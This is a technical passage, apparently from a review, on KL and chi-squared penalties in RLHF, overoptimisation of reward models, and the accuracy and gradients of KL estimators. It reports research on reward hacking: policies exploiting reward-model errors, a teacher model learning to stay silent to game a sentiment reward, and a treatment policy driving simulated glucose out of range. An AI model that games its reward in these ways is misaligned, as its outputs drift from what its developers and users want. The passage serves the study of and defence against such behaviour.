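Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's rewards looked roughly like a bell curve, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference, Starling's rewards looked light-tailed.

Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would have a reverse KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, whereas the exploit in the theorem gains a lot of reward with little divergence. With β at 0.001, though, the penalty would be 0.013, which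 is less than the gain. At such a β, training is protected from this sequence because the policy would never sample it.

The measurements are inconclusive because a light-tailed reward is evidence of a light-tailed error but not proof, and because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also expect error and utility not to be independent in practice, so their reassuring theorem may not apply.

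Later work has not overturned the finding. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. Some of its experiments therefore had to add heavy tails artificially, while others attacked the reward model with chosen tokens. In both settings, penalties based on Rényi divergence kept the proxy's scores closer to those of a stronger reward model than KL penalties did. Rényi divergence has an adjustable order that controls how heavily it penalises large probability ratios. Order 1 gives KL, and order 2 gives log(1 + chi-squared). For any order above 1, Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a fixed divergence budget limits the reward gain even under heavy tails, provided the tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ.

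### Bounded rewards

Bounding the reward prevents the worst case. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a behaviour that appears once in a thousand answers can add at most 0.001 to the average. More generally, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to at most √(KL/2), so any gain approaches zero as the KL does. Rewards from a checker that marks answers right or wrong are already bounded, and a developer can clip a learned reward.

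This removes catastrophic Goodhart, but it offers little protection at the amount of drift that real training allows. Above 2 nats, Pinsker's limit exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. With reverse KL at β = 0.1, the best policy can still make one answer 22,000 times more likely (the e^(1/β) limit described earlier). *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding a chi-squared term lowers this limit to about 1 + 1/β, or 11.

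Clipping rewards can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. The same problem applies to a rare dangerous answer, because bounding its reward does not limit the harm it does.

### Chi-squared and the accuracy of the reward model

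Chi-squared also limits how much less accurate a reward model can become as the policy moves away from the answers used to train that reward model. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on answer y, and suppose its training answers came from the reference model. Then

E_π[e] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · e] ≤ √(E_ref[(π/π_ref)²]) · √(E_ref[e²])

The first step reweights the average, and the second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Because π/π_ref averages 1 under the reference, the average of its square is 1 + chi-squared. The result is

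average error under the policy ≤ √(1 + chi-squared) × root-mean-square error in training

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use this bound for rewards between 0 and 1. When the chi-squared divergence is 1, the average error is at most 1.41 times the training error, and when it is 99, the average error is at most ten times the training error. If the labelled answers came from a model other than the reference, the bound uses the chi-squared divergence from that model, which a penalty against the reference does not control.

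A limit on KL alone doesn't cap the policy's average error at any fixed multiple of the training error, even when rewards are bounded. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by 1 and is right about all the others, and the reference gives that answer once in a million tries. The training error, measured as root-mean-square error, is then 0.001. A policy that gives the answer 10% of the time has an average error of 0.1, a hundred times larger, at a reverse KL of about 1.1 nats. If the reference gave the answer once in a trillion tries, the same policy's average error would be 100,000 times the training error, at 2.4 nats. The multiple has no limit even with KL fixed at 1 nat, because as the answer gets rarer, the frequency that KL allows the policy falls only logarithmically, much more slowly than the training error. In both examples, the average error almost equals the chi-squared bound.

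Huang and colleagues base their case for chi-squared on this property. However, the bound describes the worst case. If a reward model's errors are scattered evenly and unrelated to what training changes, the reward model can still accurately score a policy with a huge chi-squared divergence.

### Overoptimisation as a function of KL

The classic measurements are older than these theorems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled data for smaller proxies. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell, and they could fit it with two formulas in d, the square root of reverse KL:

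best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

Best-of-n samples n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to about 6 nats, correctly predicted the scores up to 10 nats.

Despite these curves, the same paper gives reasons for caution about using KL to judge how much optimisation is safe. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same number of nats can correspond to different amounts of improvement under different methods. The paper also warns that a very small but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while KL stays small. The KL penalty brought no measurable benefit in these experiments and acted much like stopping training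 earlier.

The fall in the gold score is hard to explain if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, because Kwa and colleagues expect no decline in that case. They think the most likely explanation is that errors and utility are related, so policies that exploit errors also have features that people dislike. They do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

Two later studies extend the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. Aouad and colleagues add the amount of preference data as a variable. In their theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is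 smaller. Multiplying the data by 500 therefore raises the largest useful KL by only about 6 nats.

The experiments tested the data part with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The experiments selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy, which could reach answers that those samples miss.

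### A reference that only imitates

So far the reference has stood for acceptable behaviour, but a language model only imitates the people who wrote its training data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to the imitator but far from the people. Suppose the people never take some action, and the imitator, which cannot be certain of that, takes it 0.5% of the time. The forward KL from the people to the imitator is only 0.005. For a policy identical to the imitator, the KL from the policy to the imitator is zero, but the KL from the policy to the people is infinite.

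Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that averages over every computable hypothesis about the people, with more weight on shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event, and then maximise the agent's reward. Past data cannot count against it, because it makes the same predictions as the normal hypothesis up to that event. If its program is only slightly longer, it keeps a meaningful share of the weight. A policy that follows it adds a small amount to the KL divergence once and can then maximise reward indefinitely. More training data reduces this risk very slowly, because it makes the simplest unprecedented event only a little more complex.

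To look for a practical counterpart, they used the language model Mixtral as both the reference and a simulated student. The policy played a teacher and received reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. A hard limit held total KL to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably gave a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL came early, when the teacher established the silence, and continuing it added almost none. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations 85% of the time against the 10-nat policy and 89% against the 20-nat one.

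The experiment supports the part of the theory that says a policy can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely show, while keeping the KL divergence from the imitator small. It does not test whether reward-maximising strategies are generally simple, which the theorem also requires. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it and asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a policy's KL from this imitator is at least as large as its KL from the people being imitated. Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of this imitator for language models.

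### Unseen prompts and distant outcomes

As the InstructGPT example suggested, a penalty computed on training prompts does not directly cover other prompts. Tang and colleagues split the factor √(1 + chi-squared) into one part for the change in policy and another for the change in prompts. A stronger penalty reduces only the policy part. If a kind of prompt makes up 1% of the reward model's data and 10% of real use, the prompt part is about 1.35. If that kind of prompt never appears in the data, the bound no longer applies.

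In tasks with many steps, a penalty on action probabilities can also miss large changes in outcomes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a diabetes treatment simulator, where the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin at each step, so its action probabilities stay close to the original policy's. The small differences accumulate, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. KL summed over an episode would be at least as large as the KL between the outcomes, but the usual penalty in such tasks averages over steps and can stay small.

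Their alternative is to penalise the divergence between occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. They prove a guarantee for proxies whose correlation with the true reward, under the original policy, is some positive number ρ. With both gains measured in standard deviations under that policy,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · chi-squared))

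where chi-squared is the divergence between the occupancy measures. For instance, with ρ = 0.8, a chi-squared of 1 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a guarantee of this kind.

The table shows the median true reward in the glucose task over five runs, in thousands, with the best penalty weight for each method.

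| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Original policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

Here the choice of what to compare mattered far more than the choice of divergence. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the whole reply is one action. In that setting, the true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the original model. The difference between chi-squared and KL was smaller than the variation across the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between the penalties to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, where an early action changes what the model sees next.

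## How accurate are estimates of KL made from a few samples?

A KL estimate made from a few samples can be close to the truth or wrong by a factor of five or more, depending on the formula and on what training has changed. Schulman (2020) compared the three formulas that most training libraries still use, k1, k2 and k3, in the blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*. This section covers how accurately each formula measures the size of the drift, not whether its gradient moves the model in the right direction.

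### Why programs have to sample

Reverse KL between two language models splits into one term per token position:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T]

KL_t compares the two models' next-token distributions after the first t − 1 tokens of an answer. A program can compute any one term exactly, because both models give a probability to every token in the vocabulary. But the average outside the bracket runs over far too many possible openings to enumerate.

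Schulman adds the more practical reason that code is simpler if it stores only the log-probability of the sampled token. He considers this reasonable when KL is used only as a diagnostic.

### Three formulas for one sample

Each formula uses the ratio r = π_ref(y)/π(y), where y is an answer sampled from the policy π. The ratio is below 1 if training has made y more likely and above 1 if less likely.

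The simplest estimator, k1, is −log r. Its average is reverse KL by definition, so it has no value bias. But single values can be negative, although KL never is, and when the policy is close to the reference, the positive and negative values almost cancel. The average is then much smaller than the typical size of a single value, so estimating it accurately takes many samples.

k2 is ½(log r)², which is never negative. Its average is not KL, though. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* expresses the average in terms of the variance of the log ratio:

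average of k2 = ½ · Var(log r) + ½ · KL²

When the two models are close, the variance of log r is about twice the KL and KL² is negligible, so the expected value of k2 is close to the KL. When the models are further apart, it may not be.

k3 starts from k1 and adds a control variate, a quantity whose average is known to be zero and which tends to be high when k1 is low. The quantity is r − 1:

E_π[r − 1] = Σ π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 = Σ π_ref(y) − 1 = 0

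Adding any multiple λ of r − 1 therefore leaves the average unchanged. The λ that minimises the variance depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, so Schulman chose λ = 1. Because log r is never greater than r − 1, this choice guarantees that the result is never negative:

k3 = r − 1 − log r

He tested the formulas on pairs of bell curves with equal widths. The table gives the standard deviation of a single estimate, and the bias of k2, as multiples of the true KL.

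| | True KL 0.005 | True KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| k1, standard deviation | 20 | 2 |
| k2, standard deviation | 1.42 | 1.73 |
| k3, standard deviation | 1.42 | 1.7 |
| k2, bias | 0.002 | 0.25 |

When the true KL is 0.005, k1 needs about 40,000 samples to bring its typical error down to 10% of that value, while k3 needs about 200. Shah and colleagues report that practitioners often prefer k3 to k1 because k3 has lower variance. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

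The advantage over k1 depends on distance. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, work out how k1 and the control variate vary together, and their result gives

Var(k3) = Var(k1) + Var(r) − 2 · [KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)]

k3 is therefore noisier than k1 whenever the variance of r exceeds twice the sum of the two KLs. That variance is the chi-squared divergence with the two models swapped, and it becomes enormous when the policy has nearly stopped giving an answer that the reference gives often. For Schulman's bell curves, the two formulas are equally noisy at a KL of 0.63, only slightly beyond his second test. At 2 nats, k3's standard deviation is 3.5 times k1's, and at 5 nats it is 47 times.

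When the policy is very close to the reference, rounding error can also be larger than the k3 estimate itself, as Amos (2026) shows in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*. If log r is 0.0001, k3 should be 0.000000005, but 32-bit arithmetic can round r by up to 0.00000006, more than ten times as much. Amos replaces the subtraction in k3 with a series, (log r)²/2 + (log r)³/6 + …, which avoids this loss of precision. k1 and the exact sum over the vocabulary also have rounding errors. The problem is most likely at the start of training, when policy and reference are almost identical, and it gets worse in the lower-precision formats that much training uses. Amos did not measure whether it affects the trained model.

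### The four-answer example again

In the four-answer example, Policy 1 almost stopped giving the common answer B, and Policy 2 gave the rare answer D a hundred times more often. The table covers both policies and that example's small shift of one percentage point from A to B. It gives each estimator's average and standard deviation for a single sample.

| Policy | True KL | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
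| Small shift | 0.00025 | 0.00025 ± 0.022 | 0.00025 ± 0.0002 | 0.00025 ± 0.0002 |
| Policy 1 (B dropped) | 0.36 | 0.36 ± 0.23 | 0.09 ± 0.51 | 0.36 ± 9.3 |
| Policy 2 (D raised) | 0.37 | 0.37 ± 1.41 | 1.07 ± 3.18 | 0.37 ± 1.08 |

For the small shift, k3 is about a hundred times more precise than k1. For Policy 1, k1 is more precise, with a variance of about 0.05 compared with 86 for k3. k2 is a quarter of the true value for Policy 1 and nearly three times the true value for Policy 2, so Policy 2 would appear twelve times as far from the reference as Policy 1 in a log based on k2.

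Under Policy 1, B makes k3 unreliable in small batches. The reference gives B 300 times as often as the policy does, so r is 300 and k3 is 293 when the policy produces B. That happens in only one sample in a thousand, but it accounts for 82% of k3's average. A batch of 16 samples misses B 98% of the time and then gives an estimate of about 0.065, less than a fifth of the true KL. A batch that contains B once gives about 18, or fifty times the true KL. A chart of these estimates would show a low, steady curve with an occasional spike, and removing the spikes as glitches would remove most of the KL.

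k1 copes much better, because the log ratio for B is only −5.7 and A, which gained B's probability, appears in nearly every batch. About 40 samples are enough to bring k1's typical error below 10% of the true KL. k3 would need about 67,000.

Policy 2 is harder for k1 and easier for k3. The policy gives the surprising answer, D, 10% of the time, and r for D is 0.01, so r adds little to k3. Both estimates still depend on D being sampled. A batch of 16 misses D 19% of the time, and then k1 is about −0.10 and k3 about 0.01. KL can't be negative, so k1's value is visibly wrong, but k3's could be mistaken for the KL of a model that has barely changed.

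Comparing k1 and k3 on the same batch can reveal answers missing from the batch. Their difference equals 1 minus the average of r and should be close to zero. In a typical Policy 1 batch without B, the average of r is 0.70, so the difference is 0.30, which equals the reference's probability of B.

### Measured errors, from a bandit to GPT-2

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, measured these errors in a bandit problem, which involves a single choice rather than a sequence. It had 100 options, few enough to compute the exact KL. They gave the reference random scores for the options, added random noise to those scores to get the policy, and averaged the squared error over 100 simulations. With few samples, k2 had a smaller error than k1. As the number of samples grew, k1's error kept falling, while k2's levelled off because of its bias.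 k3 had a lower error than k1 overall.

The noise they used produces a KL of roughly half a nat, about the same as in Schulman's second test. For two bell curves with that KL, k2 is more accurate than k1 with up to 16 samples and less accurate with more. So both tests are on the side of the crossover that favours k3, and neither is much evidence about policies several nats away.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on whole texts from two models with a much larger KL between them. They trained a GPT-2 model of film reviews to write positive ones, drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts, and estimated the KL from the original model. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 ± 0.16 nats and k3 gave 6.28 ± 2.54. Matching k1's precision with k3 would have taken about 250 times as many samples. As with Policy 1, the largest errors came from outputs that the original model wrote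 often and the trained one rarely did, in this case negative reviews.

k3 has no value bias in theory, and Amini and colleagues attribute its low average to numerical instability in computing r. Rare samples with huge values may also have been missing, since that produces the same shortfall in the four-answer example. They also tried estimating the best λ from 1,000 samples instead of fixing it at 1. This brought the spread back to 0.16, no better than plain k1.

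These results are for k3 computed on whole texts. GRPO computes k3 for each token and adds up the results, which gives the same average but can give a very different value for a single answer. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and log r is 0.02 for each. For the whole answer, r is e¹⁰ and k3 is about 22,000, while the per-token k3 values add up to 0.10. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) identifies the exponential in k3 as a source of instability and recommends k2 for methods that must work with whole sequences, partly because of k2's gradient. Per-token k3 can still be inaccurate at a single position if the policy has nearly stopped using a token that the reference often uses there.

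### Summing over the next token

k1, k2 and k3 all ignore most of what the models compute. When the policy draws a token, it has already worked out the probability of every alternative. Amini and colleagues use those probabilities. At each position in a sampled answer, their estimator replaces the log ratio of the token drawn with the exact KL between the two next-token distributions:

estimate = Σ_t Σ_v π(v | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) · log[π(v | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) / π_ref(v | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})]

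The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This method, called Rao–Blackwellisation, replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known, here the preceding tokens. The resulting estimate is correct on average and never negative. If the four answers in the example were single tokens, it would be 0.358 for Policy 1 every time. For longer answers, the estimate still varies because the program examines a random sample of openings.

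Replacing the sampled log ratio with the exact sum cannot raise the variance at any one position. The variance of a log ratio has two parts: how much its average varies between openings, and how much it varies around that average for a given opening. The exact sum removes only the second.

The total over a whole answer can have a higher variance than k1, although Amini and colleagues also claimed to prove that it never does. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample with two-token answers in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, which shares two authors with the earlier paper. The policy produces "ax" and "bx" half the time each. The reference produces each of these a quarter of the time and "bz" the other half.

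| Answer | k1, token by token | k1, total | Exact sums, token by token | Exact sums, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.69 + 0 | 0.69 | 0.14 + 0 | 0.14 |
| bx | −0.41 + 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.14 + 1.10 | 1.24 |

k1 is exactly right for both answers, because a low value at the first token of "bx" offsets a high value at the second. The exact sum removes the variation at the first token and, with it, the offset. The average is still 0.69, but the estimate now varies.

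Exact sums rarely raise the variance in practice. Re and colleagues compared them with k1 on eight configurations built from GPT-2, Tülu-3 and Gemma-2 models, with 512 prompts each. The exact sums reduced the overall variance in every configuration but raised it for 1.5% of individual prompts across all configurations and 12.3% of those for Tülu-3. The reduction was largest for models that were close together. For Tülu-3 and its reference, the variance fell to 77% of k1's. Between successive versions of a Gemma-2 model, it fell to between 6% and 11%, as much as using 9 to 17 times as many samples would reduce it.

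They also repeated the GPT-2 experiment. The standard deviation for a single answer was 3.32 nats with k1, 35.67 with k3 and 2.05 with the exact sums. The original figures were 0.16, 2.54 and 0.11, roughly what averaging over 512 prompts would produce. Re and colleagues then mixed k1 with the exact sums in a proportion fitted to the samples, which lowered the standard deviation to 1.90. With the ideal proportion, the mixture's variance can never exceed k1's, a guarantee that the original proof failed to establish.

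A more precise estimate is also useful during training. Amini and colleagues applied the same idea to the penalty's gradient, then trained 18 models with this method and 18 with the ordinary sampled gradient, using β between 0.01 and 0.1. The new method produced 76% of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL.

Computing the exact sum adds little arithmetic, because the final layer of a language model already does far more work for each token in the vocabulary. The main difficulty is memory. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, put typical vocabularies at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, and the exact sum needs both models' log-probabilities for every one of them at every position. For an answer of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, these take 0.6 gigabytes per model at 32-bit precision. k1 needs only the log-probabilities of the tokens drawn, which take four kilobytes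 per model.

### Keeping only the top tokens

An obvious saving is to keep only the most probable tokens. According to *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026), production systems store just the top K probabilities at each position and the total left over, and K is typically at most 20. A program can then treat the remaining tokens, the tail, as one combined token. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the result never exceeds the true KL and gives the shortfall exactly:

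missing KL = (the policy's tail probability) × (KL between the two models within the tail)

Combining the tail preserves most of the evidence that a common answer has disappeared, but it can hide the rise of a rare one. If we treat the four answers as tokens and keep each policy's top two, the combined tail for Policy 1 falls from 0.301 to 0.002, and the estimate is 0.353 against a true KL of 0.358. For Policy 2, the tail consists of C and D, and its total rises from 0.10 to 0.20. Nearly all of the increase goes to an answer that was very rare, but the estimate uses only the total, so it is 0.047 against a true KL of 0.370.

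Real tails are much smaller than in this example. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked one training run on human feedback and found that the tokens outside the top 20 held 0.6% of the probability at first and about 0.1% later. That makes the shortfall tiny at most positions, but it can add up. If the tail holds 0.1% of the probability and the two models differ by 1 nat within it, the estimate misses 1 nat over a 1,000-token answer.

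Leaving the tail out is riskier, because the remaining terms can sum to a negative number, as they do for Policy 2 (−0.09). Zhang and Ba keep the exact sum over the top tokens and add an estimate from one token drawn at random from the tail, weighted by the tail's probability. This makes the estimate correct on average for any K but adds some noise. In their synthetic test, the correction gave a smaller gradient error than omitting the tail when there were many samples, but a larger one when there were few.

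### What a KL curve can show

KL is one of the main things developers watch during training. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends tracking it along with the average reward, because the loss in reinforcement learning is a poor indicator of how well the model is doing. According to Lambert, a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. Even an imprecise estimate can detect a KL that large. The GPT-2 measurements suggest that k1, averaged over a few hundred answers, can also measure a drift of several nats to within a few per cent.

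A metric labeled "KL" may not measure drift from the reference model. For example, verl-omni's *Rollout Correction for Diffusion Training (Experimental)* lists metrics, including a direct KL estimate, k3 and chi-squared, that compare the model that generated the samples with the model being trained. These two models can stay close to each other while both move far from the reference.

Sampling settings can also make the estimate wrong, because all the averages above assume that answers come from the policy's full distribution. The library documentation quoted in a forum question, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, warns that top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens, can make the reported KL negative. Suppose a program samples only A and B from Policy 2 but still uses the full probabilities in the formula. k1 then averages −0.11, however many samples the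 program draws. k3 averages a plausible 0.01, although the true KL is 0.37. PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* documentation warns more generally that on tokens from any other source, k3 is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL. A k3 curve therefore can't reveal the problem by going negative, but a k1 curve that stays below zero points to a mismatch of this kind or to samples from an older policy. Occasional dips below zero in k1 may just be noise.

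Even a KL curve with no estimation error would not show what had changed, because it would put Policies 1 and 2 at almost the same height. Sampling noise also hides rare changes. The dangerous answer that rose to one in a thousand added only 0.006 nats to the true KL, while the GPT-2 estimate from 512 answers had a standard deviation of 0.16 with k1. Averaging about 700 such batches would reduce the standard deviation to 0.006, but training would have changed the policy long before then. Searching 3,000 sampled answers for the dangerous one would find it with 95% probability.

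## Which way does each estimator push the model?

An estimator can measure drift correctly on average and still push the model in the wrong direction, or in no consistent direction. Training uses the penalty's gradient, not its size. A program that puts an estimate into the reward or the loss computes only part of that gradient, and depending on the estimator, the missing part may be zero or the whole gradient. The derivations below treat an answer as a single choice and assume the program draws it from the current policy.

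### The two parts of the gradient

Let k(y) be any estimate computed from a sampled answer y. Its average is E_π[k] = Σ π(y) · k(y), and the model's weights affect both factors. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights, the product rule gives

∇E_π[k] = Σ ∇π(y) · k(y) + Σ π(y) · ∇k(y)

Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇log π(y), both sums are averages over the policy's own answers:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[k(y) · ∇log π(y)] + E_π[∇k(y)]

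The left-hand average is the sampling part, which comes from changes in what the policy samples. The right-hand average is the direct part, which comes from differentiating the estimate at a fixed answer. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves the formula for any function of the sample and the weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs only the sampling part because the reward for a given answer does not depend on the weights, whereas a KL estimate does.

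Subtracting the estimate from the reward gives only the sampling part of the gradient, while adding it to the loss gives only the direct part. Shah and colleagues point out that either part alone is generally wrong, and that putting the estimate in both places gives the full gradient.

In every case below, the result has the form E_π[c(y) · ∇log π(y)]. The vector ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely, and the number c(y) is the answer's multiplier. Training moves against the penalty's gradient, so answers with high multipliers tend to become rarer and answers with low ones more common. "High" means high relative to the average, because a constant multiplier has no effect:

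E_π[∇log π(y)] = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

### From estimate to gradient

k1 is log π(y) − log π_ref(y). The reference never changes, so the derivative of k1 is just ∇log π(y). The direct part therefore has a multiplier of 1 for every answer and averages to zero, which leaves the sampling part as the true gradient of reverse KL:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[−log r · ∇log π(y)]

k1 in the reward gives this gradient. k1 in the loss gives only the part that averages to zero. The reference model has dropped out of that part entirely, so a developer could swap in a different reference without changing a single update. What remains is noise. When Tang and Munos used k1 in the loss to pull a policy towards a target in their 100-option bandit problem, the KL between the two went up.

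Differentiating k2, which is ½(log r)², gives −log r · ∇log π(y). This has the same multiplier as k1 in the reward, so k2 in the loss gives the true reverse-KL gradient. The average of k2 is not KL, and the loss omits the sampling part of its gradient, but these two errors cancel. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states the equivalence of k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss as a theorem. Liu and colleagues present it as new, but Tang and Munos had already shown that differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient.

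The equivalence can fail when a program rescales rewards. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation within its group of answers, but it doesn't rescale a penalty in the loss. If one answer in eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the reward triples relative to the penalty; if four are correct, the reward doubles. A penalty inside the reward is divided by the same standard deviation, so the relative weight of the two stays the same.

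For k3, differentiating r − 1 − log r gives (1 − r) · ∇log π(y). To see which divergence this belongs to, differentiate forward KL, whose average runs over the reference's answers and so has no sampling part:

∇KL(π_ref‖π) = −E_ref[∇log π(y)] = −E_π[r · ∇log π(y)] = E_π[(1 − r) · ∇log π(y)]

The middle step reweights the average from the reference's answers to the policy's, and the last adds a constant multiplier of 1, which changes nothing. k3 in the loss, the version that GRPO uses, therefore pushes the policy down the gradient of forward KL, while its value on the dashboard estimates reverse KL. (Tang and Munos swap the names and call this direction "reverse".)

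k3 in the reward has its own value as the multiplier. Splitting r − 1 − log r into −log r and −(1 − r) gives

E_π[(r − 1 − log r) · ∇log π(y)] = ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

This identity follows from expressions that Shah and colleagues published, though they say only that the gradient is biased. The identity means that training lowers reverse KL while raising forward KL.

The table gives the multiplier for answers that have become more or less common than under the reference.

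| Placement | Multiplier | Raised 10× | Raised 100× | Raised 1,000× | Lowered 300× | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −log r | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | −5.7 | Reverse KL |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Zero |
| k2 in the loss | −log r | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | −5.7 | Reverse KL |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − r | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 | −299 | Forward KL |
| k3 in the reward | r − 1 − log r | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 293 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

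k3 in the loss hardly distinguishes a tenfold rise from a thousandfold one. Liu and colleagues expect this to matter most late in training, when the policy gives many of its answers more often than the reference did. Suppose β is 0.1 and a rare answer earns 0.2 more than the current average reward. With k1 in the reward, the penalty stops the answer's rise at about seven times its reference probability, as long as the overall KL is small. With k3 in the loss, the resistance never exceeds 0.1, so the answer keeps gaining probability until it is common enough to raise the average reward and shrink its own lead.

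Both papers also checked gradients in problems small enough for exact calculation. Shah and colleagues used a model of binary sequences and ran 200 trials of 1,000 samples each. Gradient bias stayed low for k1 in the reward and was highest for k3 in the reward. Tang and Munos added a reward to their bandit problem and compared the trained policy with the best policies under forward and reverse KL. With k3 in the loss, the trained policy approached the forward-KL optimum and stayed far from the reverse-KL optimum.

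### The push on each answer

The multiplier is only half of the story, because an answer also has to be sampled before its multiplier can do anything. To see the combined effect, give each of the four answers in the running example its own adjustable score, and let the probabilities be proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Tang and Munos set up their bandit in the same way. The average push on an answer's score is then

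push on y = π(y) × (average multiplier − multiplier of y)

For forward KL, this simplifies to π_ref(y) − π(y), the old probability minus the new one. The table applies the formula to Policy 1, which has almost stopped giving B, and to Policy 2, which gives D a hundred times more often. A positive value means that the update makes the answer more common.

| Policy and answer | Probability, reference → policy | k1 in the reward, k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss | k3 in the reward |
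|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, A | 0.60 → 0.899 | −0.042 | −0.299 | +0.257 |
| Policy 1, B | 0.30 → 0.001 | +0.006 | +0.299 | −0.293 |
| Policy 1, C | 0.099, unchanged | +0.035 | 0 | +0.035 |
| Policy 1, D | 0.001, unchanged | +0.0004 | 0 | +0.0004 |
| Policy 2, A | 0.60 → 0.501 | +0.276 | +0.099 | +0.177 |
| Policy 2, B | 0.30, unchanged | +0.111 | 0 | +0.111 |
| Policy 2, C | 0.099, unchanged | +0.037 | 0 | +0.037 |
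| Policy 2, D | 0.001 → 0.100 | −0.424 | −0.099 | −0.325 |

Reverse KL gives Policies 1 and 2 almost the same penalty, but its gradient pushes D down hard and barely raises B. The policy now almost never gives B, so B's multiplier of −5.7 has a weight of only 0.001. The push on B is much stronger earlier in B's decline. If B had fallen only to 0.15, with A at 0.75, the push would be +0.11. A correct reverse-KL penalty therefore resists the loss of a common answer but does little to restore one that has already gone. Forward KL pushes B up about 50 times as hard as reverse KL does, and pushes D down about a quarter as hard.

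These figures depend on each answer having its own score. In a language model, all answers share the same weights, so an update that lowers A may raise or lower B for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

### k3 in the reward pushes out lost answers

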